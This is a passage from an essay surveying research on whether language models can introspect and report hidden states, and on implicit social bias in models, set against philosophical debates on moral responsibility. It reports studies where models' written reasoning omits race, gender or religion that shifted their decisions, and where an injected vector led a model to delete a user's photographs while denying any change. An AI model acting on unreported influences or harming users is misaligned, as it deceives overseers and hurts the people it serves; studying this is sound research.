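Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found recoverable information in untrained networks. They gave a model nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its hidden states at one of them. They then used a probe at the end of the prompt to identify the altered sentence. In a network with 32 billion random parameters, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe with shuffled labels. The alteration had left a trace at later positions in the text, but an untrained network has no ability to use it.

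A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the logic task above, a probe given only the conclusion still had an AUC of 0.817, because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. When the same researchers had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did.

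To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behavior changes. This matters for the comparison with Professor P, whose students have a complaint because her association lowers their marks. They would have no complaint if a brain scan could reveal the association but it never affected anything she did.

### Asking a model about its own language

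A model's reports have a weakness similar to that of probes. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can describe an internal state accurately even if its description does not depend on that state. The model might have learned the description from its training text.

*Looking Inward* (2024) offered early evidence that models have some insight into their own behavior. The researchers trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained on the same facts about their behavior. The researchers suggested that a model might do this by simulating what it would do. The advantage held only for simple tasks and disappeared when the situation called for a longer response, such as a movie review.

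Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model might predict itself better than another model can simply because the two are different kinds of model. They therefore compared 21 models, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

They measured what each model had learned about grammar in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep":

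$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other method asks the model which sentence is better English. Models usually favored the grammatical sentence under both methods, but the two methods agreed only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The same was true when the researchers asked the models which of two words would come next in a text.

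Song and colleagues conclude that the models answered from real knowledge of grammar, but without special access to the knowledge that shapes their own sentences. People did better in the German studies of implicit bias, where they predicted their own scores more accurately than strangers did. But their test was much easier, because they were compared with strangers, while each model was compared with a nearly identical one.

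### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection by putting a known state into the model. To find a vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded the hidden state that followed the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it noticed one. While the model answered, Lindsey added the "dust" vector to its hidden states.

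A good answer had to meet four conditions. It had to be accurate and depend on the injected state. That dependence had to run through the model's internal processing, so an answer did not count if the model worked out the concept by reading its own earlier words. The model also had to register that it was in an unusual state, not merely output the word "dust". Lindsey has only indirect evidence that answers met the last condition.

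Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the two best performers among the Anthropic models in the study. In about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength, it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injected vectors did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the result.

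Some of the failures look more like implicit bias than the successes do. After one injection of "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept affected its answer even though it denied noticing the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. Its account of its intentions depended on its earlier internal state, and Lindsey could make the account false by changing that state.

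Lindsey also found that models have a little control over their hidden states. When a model was told to think about aquariums while copying out a sentence, its hidden states represented aquariums more strongly than when it was told not to think about them. Even when it was told not to, its hidden states represented aquariums more strongly than usual.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether such results show introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires both that a report depend on more than the model's input and that the model represent facts about its own states. A one-line program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state was unusually large. It would be right about many injections without representing anything about itself.

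The researchers added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they injected nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed a version of Lindsey's test, yet they often described these trials as injections. Even when given a third answer option for manipulation through the prompt, they could not reliably distinguish it from injection. The researchers conclude that the models may detect only that something is odd. They could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders cannot alter them.

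Singh and colleagues also reexamined a study in which models seemed to detect which of their two conflicting beliefs was stronger, for instance when a prompt included the claim that the capital of France was Rome. A simple classifier given only the two names, before the model had processed them in context, did at least as well as the models. So the models might have answered from the names alone, without using information about their internal states.

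The objection about oddness is weaker against Opus 4.1, which had to detect a disturbance and also name the concept. But people can also sense that something is odd without knowing the source, as some do while taking an IAT.

### When reports begin to match behavior

Smaller models can fail to detect even that something is odd. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal processing of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance (AUC 0.5007). In the two models for which Ferrara calibrated the strength of the alterations most carefully, a linear probe on the same hidden states was right 95.8% and 75.0% of the time. A model that Ferrara trained to report the alterations correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, although the alterations used directions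 that were not in its training.

One of the untrained models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial, so its answers alone showed no effect of the alteration. But it stated lower confidence in that answer after an alteration, and comparing its confidence across many trials distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones better than chance (AUC 0.647).

Rubin and colleagues saw this kind of ability emerge during ordinary training. They asked their 32-billion-parameter model to identify which sentence had been altered. Early in training, a probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. In the released version, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%, although nobody had trained the model for the task. But when the researchers added the vector six layers later, the model's accuracy dropped to 37.7%. A model that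 fails one version of such a test may therefore pass another.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a state that a model learns instead of one that researchers inject. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines that differed in price, noise and three other features. Each character preferred the product with the higher value of

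$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i x_i$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a feature on a common scale and *p<sub>i</sub>* is how much the character cares about it. The model never saw these weights during training, only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each feature.

Partway through training, the weights that best explained the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but only at 0.25 with the weights the model reported. The model had learned to choose according to the characters' preferences but could barely describe them. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, even though the researchers never trained the model to report anything.

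To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers then removed parts of what it had learned, one layer at a time. They found that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. Training only about the first quarter to half of the layers markedly improved the reports of a smaller model that otherwise failed to describe its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that preferences must sit early enough for later layers to put them into words. Neither their study nor Rubin's proves this, but Rubin's results fit the idea, since the model there reported alterations better when they entered at the first layer.

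They also compared the parts of the model that contributed to choosing with the parts that contributed to reporting. The overlap was greater in models with accurate reports (0.34 on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern) than in models with inaccurate ones (0.08). This suggests that the accurate reports came from the same source as the choices rather than matching them by luck. Individual scores varied too much for the method to be used to certify any single model.

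### An injected "pain" state

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in several models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. In a later study, from November 2026, adding this direction to the hidden states of specially trained models made them more willing to delete a user's photographs. The direction is called "pain", but the name does not imply that the models feel anything.

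*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tests whether models can report this state. Ferrara added the vector to the hidden states of three models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while they wrote answers to neutral tasks. In a new turn, Ferrara asked each model whether anything had changed and had it choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. As a control, Ferrara gave the model the same altered answer without the vector, to measure how much it could infer from that answer alone.

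The state clearly affected behavior. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, had to choose between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain vector and in 16% to 29% under a sadness vector of the same size. The effect was less specific to pain in other versions of the task. When the alternative was a button that did nothing, sadness could cause about as much harm as pain. In one of those versions, the model deleted the user's files in 67.3% of trials when the harmful button came first and in 9.4% when it came second, so the vector partly pushed it toward the first option.

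A linear probe also detected the state, distinguishing pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the model was about to give its report.

Yet Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials with the vector. Half of these trials used a version of the model further trained not to deny having feelings, so a trained habit of denial does not explain why it never named pain. When Ferrara kept the vector on during the question and the report, at about the strength used in the earlier work, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of its reports.

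The label "pain" might be wrong. When Ferrara applied the vector to one model and asked it to complete sentences such as "I feel", it often used words like "guilty" and "ashamed", and never words for physical pain. A model in this state might have good reason not to call it pain, but it could still have reported sadness or some other change. Without the extra training, Qwen2.5-32B instead said in every report that nothing had changed.

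Another model could sometimes detect the state from the text. When Ferrara gave answers from the strongest injections to a model without the vector, as if someone else had written them, it judged that 15% to 79% of them expressed pain, depending on which model had written them. Adding the vector back could make reports of pain rarer. After choosing a harmful button, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named pain in 5.8% of trials with the vector and in 15.2% when it only reread the transcript.

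The models learned to report particular states they had not reported before, but they did not gain a general ability to describe their own condition. After training on 80 tasks, they identified the injected state correctly in all 40 new tasks, even though the visible text was the same for every state. But when Ferrara trained models to report six states and then injected five others, they almost always failed to name the new ones. The Qwen model called sadness "pain" every time.

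### How close this comes to an implicit attitude

The pain state fits much of the standard description of an implicit attitude. It affects choices, an outside test can detect it, and the model denies it when asked. Someone reading the model's words may also notice it, much as a student may notice Professor P's coldness even if the professor does not.

The causal evidence here is stronger than anything psychologists have for implicit bias. Ferrara could switch the state on and off while keeping the task the same, and so show that it caused the change in behavior. Nobody can do this with Professor P's associations, and studies of people mostly rely on weak correlations between test scores and behavior.

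The models were also much worse at reporting their pain state than people are at reporting their implicit biases. People can predict which of their biases are larger, though they may be inferring this. So the pain state is closer to the older idea of a completely unconscious bias than to what psychologists now find in people.

The pain vector also differs from an implicit bias in content. It was present throughout each task, whatever the subject, while an implicit bias concerns a particular group and matters when a member of that group is involved. This makes the vector more like a mood. A person in a bad mood may also treat others harshly and insist that nothing is wrong.

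The most important difference is where the state came from. Professor P acquired her associations by living in a particular society, whereas Ferrara added the pain vector from outside and could remove it at any time. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* treats whether a reported state is natural as a separate question. By this standard, the learned preferences for washing machines resemble implicit bias more closely, because the model acquired them through training and they influenced its choices before it could describe them. But the preferences belonged to fictional characters, and the researchers designed the training to produce them.

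### Three kinds of unreported information

Some information in a model is unused, meaning that a probe can recover it but changing it would not affect what the model does. Other information is used but unreported, meaning that it affects behavior but the model fails to describe it under a fair range of questions. Information can also be reportable under another question, meaning that the first answer omits it but a different prompt or a different way of reading the output reveals it.

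| Case | Effect on behavior | What happens when someone asks | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sentence in an untrained network | None shown | The network cannot answer | Unused |
| Logic verdicts in the smallest model | None until the prompt or threshold changes | Four worked examples bring most of them out | Reportable under another question |
| Facts such as the maker of the Volvo B58 | Little effect on the written answer | Asking the model to check an answer helps, but not fully | Partly reportable under another question |
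| Characters' preferences early in training | They guide choices | The reports barely match the choices | Used but unreported |
| Injected pain state | It changes choices | The model almost never names it | Used but unreported |

A case's classification can change. The characters' preferences became reportable with more training, and a new question may elicit something that earlier questions did not. The label "used but unreported" therefore applies to a particular model and the questions researchers have tried so far.

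The analogy with implicit bias applies only to information that a model uses but cannot report. Information the model does not use has no effect for which anyone could be responsible. If the model can report the information when asked a different question, the first step of the argument fails for that case. A probe reading cannot show which of these cases holds, so the evidence for hidden knowledge does not by itself support the analogy.

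The medical assistant has not yet been shown to use information it cannot report, either. If the man asked directly whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin and the assistant said yes, it could report the information when asked a different question. If it said no, and changing the information in its hidden states changed none of its answers, the information would be unused. To show that the information was used but unreported, the developer would have to find that it changed the assistant's advice in a way the assistant could not describe.

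In the two clearest examples in the table, researchers put the state in the model on purpose, by injection or special training. A social bias that a model learned from ordinary text would be closer to Professor P's bias if it changed the model's decisions and the model did not report it.

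## Tests for implicit bias in language models

A person can sincerely reject a stereotype and still show signs of it on an indirect test. Researchers have looked for a similar gap in language models. They ask a model directly about a social group, then give it a task in which a stereotype could affect the result without being mentioned. Some tasks come from the psychology of implicit bias, while others imitate real decisions such as screening job applicants. Unlike the "pain" state that Ferrara injected, any bias the researchers find comes from the model's ordinary training.

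### A word test modeled on the IAT

GPT-4 did well on the direct tests of prejudice in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). When asked ambiguous questions that invited a stereotyped answer, it correctly replied 98% of the time that it did not have enough information. In a set of yes-or-no decisions about individuals, it said yes for 91% of Black people and 89% of white people.

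The researchers then turned the IAT into a written prompt. One version lists fourteen words in random order, seven about home and family (such as "wedding") and seven about work (such as "salary"). The model has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each word. Another version uses school subjects and the words "girl" and "boy". In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them sciences. The score for that reply is

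$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{humanities marked "girl"}}{\text{all marked "girl"}} + \frac{\text{sciences marked "boy"}}{\text{all marked "boy"}} - 1 = \frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 = 0.43$$

A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means that every word followed the stereotype, and −1 means that every word went against it.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four smaller models based on Llama. The average bias score was 0.24. It was 0.39 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus, but 0.03 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Instructing GPT-4 to treat all groups equally lowered its average from 0.40 to 0.24.

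### From word choices to decisions

For each stereotype, the researchers also wrote a matching decision. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In another, it recommends one of two candidates for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. On average, 65% of decisions followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model.

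GPT-4 was much less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it compared two people. It agreed that a female student should study science 91% of the time, and that she should study humanities 100% of the time.

To see whether word choices predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in one conversation and fitted the equation

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = 0.46 + 0.99 \times \text{bias}$$

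where *P* is the probability of a decision against the marginalized group. Raising the word score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of such a decision by about 2.7, which takes *P* from 61% to 81%. The correlation between the two tasks was 0.35, higher than the average correlations between people's implicit test scores and their behavior.

This probably overstates how well the word test predicts decisions in general. The decisions closely mirrored the word lists, and GPT-4 could see its earlier word choices when it made them, so it may simply have stayed consistent with its own text. The link is much weaker in the averages that Bai and colleagues published for the two tasks run separately on all eight models:

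| Stereotype | Word score (0 = no bias) | Decisions that fit (50% = no bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skin with negative words | 0.78 | 54% |
| "Black" with negative words | 0.71 | 64% |
| Women with home, men with career | 0.36 | 74% |
| Typically Black names | −0.03 | 72% |
| Typically Asian names | −0.03 | 78% |

Across all 21 stereotypes, the two sets of averages are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). The decisions varied a lot in kind, and some models refused to make some of them, so the associations could still affect decisions. But a score near zero on the word test does not guarantee fair decisions. The high scores for "black" and for dark skin may partly reflect uses of these words unrelated to people, as in "a black mood".

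### Whether the word test measures anything implicit

The IAT measures how fast people respond, while the word test records which words a model chooses. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly. They use "implicit" for a bias that an indirect method reveals, and make no claim about whether such bias is conscious in models or in people.

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) examined this objection by giving the word test to people. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that mixes in words from languages such as Sranan and Papiamento. Forty Dutch speakers matched Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names that did or did not suggest a migrant background. Their average score was 0.84, and in 100 of 160 tests they matched every word to the expected name. The researchers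 suspect that the participants noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. If so, the test measures an explicit attitude in people, even though it is indirect.

The same study tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models with higher scores on the word test also gave more stereotyped ratings when asked directly about Straattaal (a correlation of 0.58). Among people, the correlation between IAT scores and direct ratings was only 0.19. The two tests may therefore measure the same learned associations in a model, rather than separate implicit and explicit ones. However, Straattaal's link with migrant communities is well documented, so a model may be less likely to deny it than to deny a link between black people and guilt. The result may not extend to stereotypes that developers train models to avoid.

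A second objection concerns the "explicit" side of the comparison. Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist who helped develop the IAT, describes in Social Science Space's *Quick Insight* (2026) how she and a colleague asked ChatGPT about its implicit biases in early 2023. It replied, "I am a white male." A month later, it answered at length that it was a machine without biases, though it might reflect those of the people who wrote its training data. Banaji compares the change to a parent teaching a child not to comment on a stranger's weight. She assumes that the earlier associations are still there.

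The computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024) that fine-tuning, a further round of training that developers use to discourage offensive answers, changes a model's responses only to certain kinds of prompts. Researchers who test other kinds should expect to find the old associations, and the size of the bias will depend on the prompts they choose. On this view, GPT-4's egalitarian answers and its word choices are responses to different prompts, and neither has a better claim to be the model's real attitude.

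Some evidence suggests that the egalitarian training does more than shape answers to direct questions. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) gave the word test to newer models with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 showed no significant change.

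Reasoning made no significant difference to associations unrelated to social groups, such as the one between "cause" and unpleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in the values that developers trained into the models, which would explain why it affected only social stereotypes. They also acknowledge that the reasoning models may be just as biased but better at this test, much as people can learn to get better at the IAT.

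### Hiring decisions that the reasoning does not explain

Hiring tests avoid much of this dispute because they measure the outcome directly. Researchers give a model the same resume under two different names, so any consistent difference in its decisions must come from the names.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran such a test on models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every prompt warned against discrimination. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favoring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps remained after the researchers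 removed language about diversity from one company's description.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or gender as a reason. They looked especially closely at 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and the model did not acknowledge this in any of its explanations.

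*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search and extended it to loans and university admissions. One language model suggests features that might affect a decision, and the researchers create pairs of applications that differ in only one feature. They count a feature as an "unverbalized bias" if it shifts decisions in one direction and the model making the decisions cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

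Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that differed within a pair.

In hiring, the unverbalized biases of the seven models were about 3 to 5 points. Across the three tasks, every unverbalized gender bias favored women and every unverbalized racial bias favored minorities. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unverbalized biases than the other models, partly because it often mentioned race and gender. In the loan task, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The method counts such a remark as a mention even if the background did affect the decision, so it leaves out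 the cases most like Professor P, who would say that race plays no part in her marking.

The direction of racial bias has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favored white-sounding names by 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Every later model either favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant difference. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. The models answered only "yes" or "no", so the study provides no evidence about their reasoning.

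Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models to behave may explain the reversal, though they did not test this. The reversal also makes the word test hard to use as a warning of biased decisions. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4o had nearly the same stereotyped associations as GPT-4, but Karvonen and Marks found that GPT-4o favored Black candidates, so a developer who relied on the word test could have expected the opposite bias.

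These studies are closer to Professor P's case than the injected states were. But they do not show whether a model could report the influence of race or gender if someone asked about it directly or showed the model both versions of its decision.

### Removing the effect of race inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also changed how four open models represented race and gender. For each layer, they found a direction that separates hidden states for white-associated names from those for Black-associated names, and another for gender. They then moved every hidden state to the midpoint between the two groups:

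$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - m)\,u$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *u* is the unit-length direction and *m* is the midpoint. If the average position along *u* were 3 for white names and 1 for Black names, the edit would put every resume at 2. The edit reduced the gaps from up to 11 points to below 2.5 points.

This is evidence that the models used the information about race, which a successful probe alone cannot show. The researchers edited open models and checked the reasoning of commercial ones, so they did not show that an internal representation of race drove a model's decisions while the same model's reasoning omitted race.

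### Bias through proxies

Removing names from resumes may not be enough to prevent racial bias. Karvonen and Marks gave models anonymous resumes that mentioned either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. The researchers had built the edit described above from other data, but it still greatly reduced this bias, so the models had probably inferred race from the college.

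Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found a similar problem with anonymous resumes in Singapore, but these models favored candidates who appeared to be Chinese or white men. The models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Asking the models for an explanation sometimes made the bias worse. Professor P would face the same difficulty if an essay's subject or style suggested who had written it.

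A proxy is a trait, such as a college or a hobby, that stands in for race or gender. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that proxies reveal a structure that human and algorithmic bias share. In both, bias can emerge from patterns of information processing that look harmless, without the person or program representing the stereotype itself. For example, a program that ranks applicants by how closely they resemble past employees, most of whom were men who played rugby, could disadvantage women without storing anything about women. A manager who trusts applicants who remind her of successful colleagues could do the same without believing that men are better workers.

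Johnson thinks this makes bias hard to find and correct, because there may be no prejudiced belief or rule to remove. Ignoring the proxies can also make judgments less accurate, since a feature such as fluency in a language may both indicate ethnicity and matter for the job.

The college experiment only partly fits Johnson's description. If the models inferred race and then used it, they did represent the group, though not necessarily a stereotype about it. In the rugby example, the proxy affects the ranking directly, so an edit that removed information about gender might leave the bias in place.

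Johnson's account undermines one reason for blaming Professor P but not a model, namely that she holds a prejudiced belief and the model has no beliefs of that kind. If her bias can also work without such a belief, any difference in responsibility between her and the model must have another basis. That basis could be her ability to understand why unfair marking wrongs her students, which is the sort of capacity that Vallor and Vierkant say present-day machines lack. A shared structure of bias does not show that models have this capacity, so it does not establish the fifth step of the argument from analogy.

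Responsibility for correcting bias depends less on how the bias works. An employer can compare a model's decisions on matched applications and correct the unfair ones without finding a stereotype inside the model.

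## Arguments over whether being unaware excuses

Professor P did not know that she was marking black students down, and ignorance is often a good excuse. In 1999 the psychologist John Bargh asked how anyone could be responsible for discrimination that happens without awareness or intention. If nobody can be responsible for it, the fourth step of the argument from analogy fails for people who are unaware of their bias.

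The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* identifies three disputes: what a person must be aware of, what kind of awareness she needs, and whether she needs to be aware at all.

### Saul's and Levy's case for an excuse

Jennifer Saul gave a short argument for excusing some people in 2013, which Washington and Kelly, in *Who's Responsible for This?*, quote before arguing for a stricter view. It has two premises:

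1. Nobody deserves blame for a bias that she is completely unaware of and that results solely from living in a sexist culture.
2. Some people's biases meet both conditions.
3. Therefore some biases are not blameworthy.

This conclusion applies only to having a bias, not to acting on it, and Saul does not excuse people who learn that they are probably biased and do nothing. It also applies only to people who are "completely" unaware of their biases, and someone who can predict her own scores on implicit tests is at least partly aware of hers.

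The medical assistant did not choose the text it learned from, so by Saul's reasoning it would not be to blame for its hidden state, even if having information about warfarin were wrong. Her reasoning also implies that the developer can deserve blame for not looking for such omissions once it knows they are likely.

Neil Levy defends a broader excuse that also covers biased acts. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, summarizes his view: a person deserves blame for a bad act only if she is conscious of at least some of the facts that make it bad. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* gives Levy's two reasons, which concern control and self-expression. The argument can be reconstructed like this:

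1. A person deserves blame for a bad feature of her act only if she controlled that feature or it expressed who she is.
2. She controls it only if she is conscious of the facts that make the act bad.
3. It expresses who she is only if she is conscious of those same facts.
4. People who act on implicit biases are often not conscious of those facts.
5. Therefore they often do not deserve blame for what is biased in their acts.

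The Philosophers' Magazine's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy* explains the third premise. Levy holds that a person's real self consists of all her attitudes together. When information is conscious, many parts of her mind can use it, so she can compare it with her other beliefs and values and reject it if they conflict. Professor P would reject her association between white people and intellect if she compared it with her belief in equality, but she does not make that comparison.

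Levy calls information "conscious" when it is "personally available", meaning that the person can easily retrieve it for use in reasoning and it is already shaping what she does. It need not feel like anything. Retrieval is easy if many ordinary cues would bring the information to mind, without special prompting such as a leading question. Levy does not require people to be conscious of everything that influences them, since then nobody would be responsible for anything.

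One of Levy's examples is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove 23 kilometers to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law and injured his father-in-law. The court accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him. Levy suggests that sleepwalkers follow learned scripts, which can produce complex behavior but adjust poorly to new information. Professor P is a less extreme case, because she is awake, knows that she is marking, and is unaware only that race affects the mark.

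False explanations can keep people unaware of their biases. In a blog post, *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, Levy notes that people often invent plausible reasons for biased decisions. A manager might prefer a male applicant to a female one and cite his degree, though she would have cited something else if the woman had held the degree. Since the manager believes her explanation, she sees nothing to correct.

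Levy wrote about people, but his definition can be applied to a language model without first settling whether the model has experiences. When the man with the sore knee asked whether there was anything else he should know, an ordinary cue in a medical conversation, the assistant gave no warning. Suppose it warns him only if he asks whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. That is a leading question, so the information was not personally available, and Levy's condition would excuse the omission. A model that met the condition would not automatically deserve blame, because Levy argues only that consciousness is necessary for blame.

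### Holroyd's and Sher's replies

Holroyd (2012) rejects the claim that being unaware of a bias excuses people for its influence. This claim depends on the premise that people are responsible for a decision only if they are aware of the mental states that influenced it. Hardly anyone meets this condition, even after careful thought. The premise would excuse open racists as well as Professor P, since they too are unaware of much that influences them. Some philosophers accept that people are rarely or never responsible, but they cannot then use the premise to treat implicit bias as a special excuse.

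This objection is weaker against Levy, who requires only awareness of the facts that make an act bad. An open racist who rejects black applicants knows those facts. Levy's condition still excuses many people who forget or fail to notice things, and he accepts that people are responsible less often than we thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses volitionism, a strict awareness view that would require us to revise most ordinary judgments of blame.

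Levy also distrusts those judgments when they are about implicit bias. In another post, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, he argues that our intuitions about blame work well for acts caused by beliefs and desires, but that implicit attitudes are neither. If he is right, our intuitions about language models may be even less reliable, because a model's states could differ more from beliefs and desires than implicit attitudes do.

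In his 2009 book *Who Knew?*, the philosopher George Sher argues against what he calls the "searchlight view", on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes two of his nine counterexamples. Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics and shoots her own son, thinking he is a burglar. Julian, a ferry pilot, lets his mind wander to his girlfriend and hits rocks that are marked on his chart. Both seem responsible, even though neither is aware of doing wrong.

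Sher thinks the searchlight view confuses two perspectives. While Julian is steering, he can use only what he is aware of. Other people judging him afterwards can also consider what he should have been aware of. On Sher's account, a person who acts voluntarily is responsible for a wrong she does not recognize if three things are true:

1. She had evidence that the act was wrong.
2. Her failure to recognize this fell below a standard that applied to her.
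3. Her own attitudes, dispositions and traits caused the failure.

The standard covers only things Joliet was able to recognize and had to recognize to do her duty. The third condition connects the failure to her. Without it, saying that she should have known would mean only that she unknowingly broke two rules instead of one. She meets the condition if her tendency to panic is part of who she is.

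Holroyd (2014) argues that whether people are excused for failing to notice bias in their own behavior depends on why they fail. Professor P's ignorance would be worse if it came from self-deception than if it came from an honest mistake. She also did not need psychologists to alert her to racial bias because, as Holroyd and colleagues point out, people subjected to it were describing it before anyone measured it with reaction times.

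Sher's examples may not show that the people in them deserve blame. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that "Is Julian responsible?" could be about whether he should lose his license or whether his friends should think less of him, and each might require a different kind of awareness. *Unwitting Behavior and Responsibility* (2011) raises the related worry that Sher may have justified only a superficial form of responsibility. After reading Sher, a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, still doubts that the law should punish negligence. Most defenders of such punishment want to spare people who are merely clumsy, but they have no fair way to tell clumsy people from indifferent ones.

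The assistant could meet the first two of Sher's conditions. The man mentioned both drugs, and leaving out the warning falls below any reasonable standard for medical advice. The third condition is harder to meet because Sher identifies a person with the states that sustain her characteristic patterns of conscious and rational activity, and nobody has shown that the assistant has a self of this kind. Its omission might be closer to clumsiness than to indifference. An engineer who skipped the safety tests because she was impatient to release the product would meet all three conditions more easily.

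### Madva's argument from partial awareness

Another reply accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires awareness, but holds that people often have enough of it. Madva (2017) argues this in *Implicit Bias, Moods, and Moral Responsibility*. In a 1991 study by Patricia Devine and her colleagues, over 70% of participants reported a significant gap between how they would and should react in situations such as a black person sitting down next to them on a bus. In a 2015 study, Erin Cooley and her colleagues told some participants that any negative gut feelings about same-sex couples reflected their genuine attitudes. Those with stronger implicit bias then became more likely to oppose gay marriage. When the researchers described the feelings as not genuine, implicitly biased participants were likely to support it. This would be hard to explain if they had no access to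 the feelings.

Madva compares an implicit bias to a bad mood. In his example, Gertie is grumpy without noticing it and snaps at a friend, who can reasonably expect an apology. The mood makes Gertie less blameworthy but doesn't excuse her entirely. Madva thinks she feels the mood without attending to it, and that people often experience their biases the same way. Since awareness comes in degrees, he concludes that responsibility does too.

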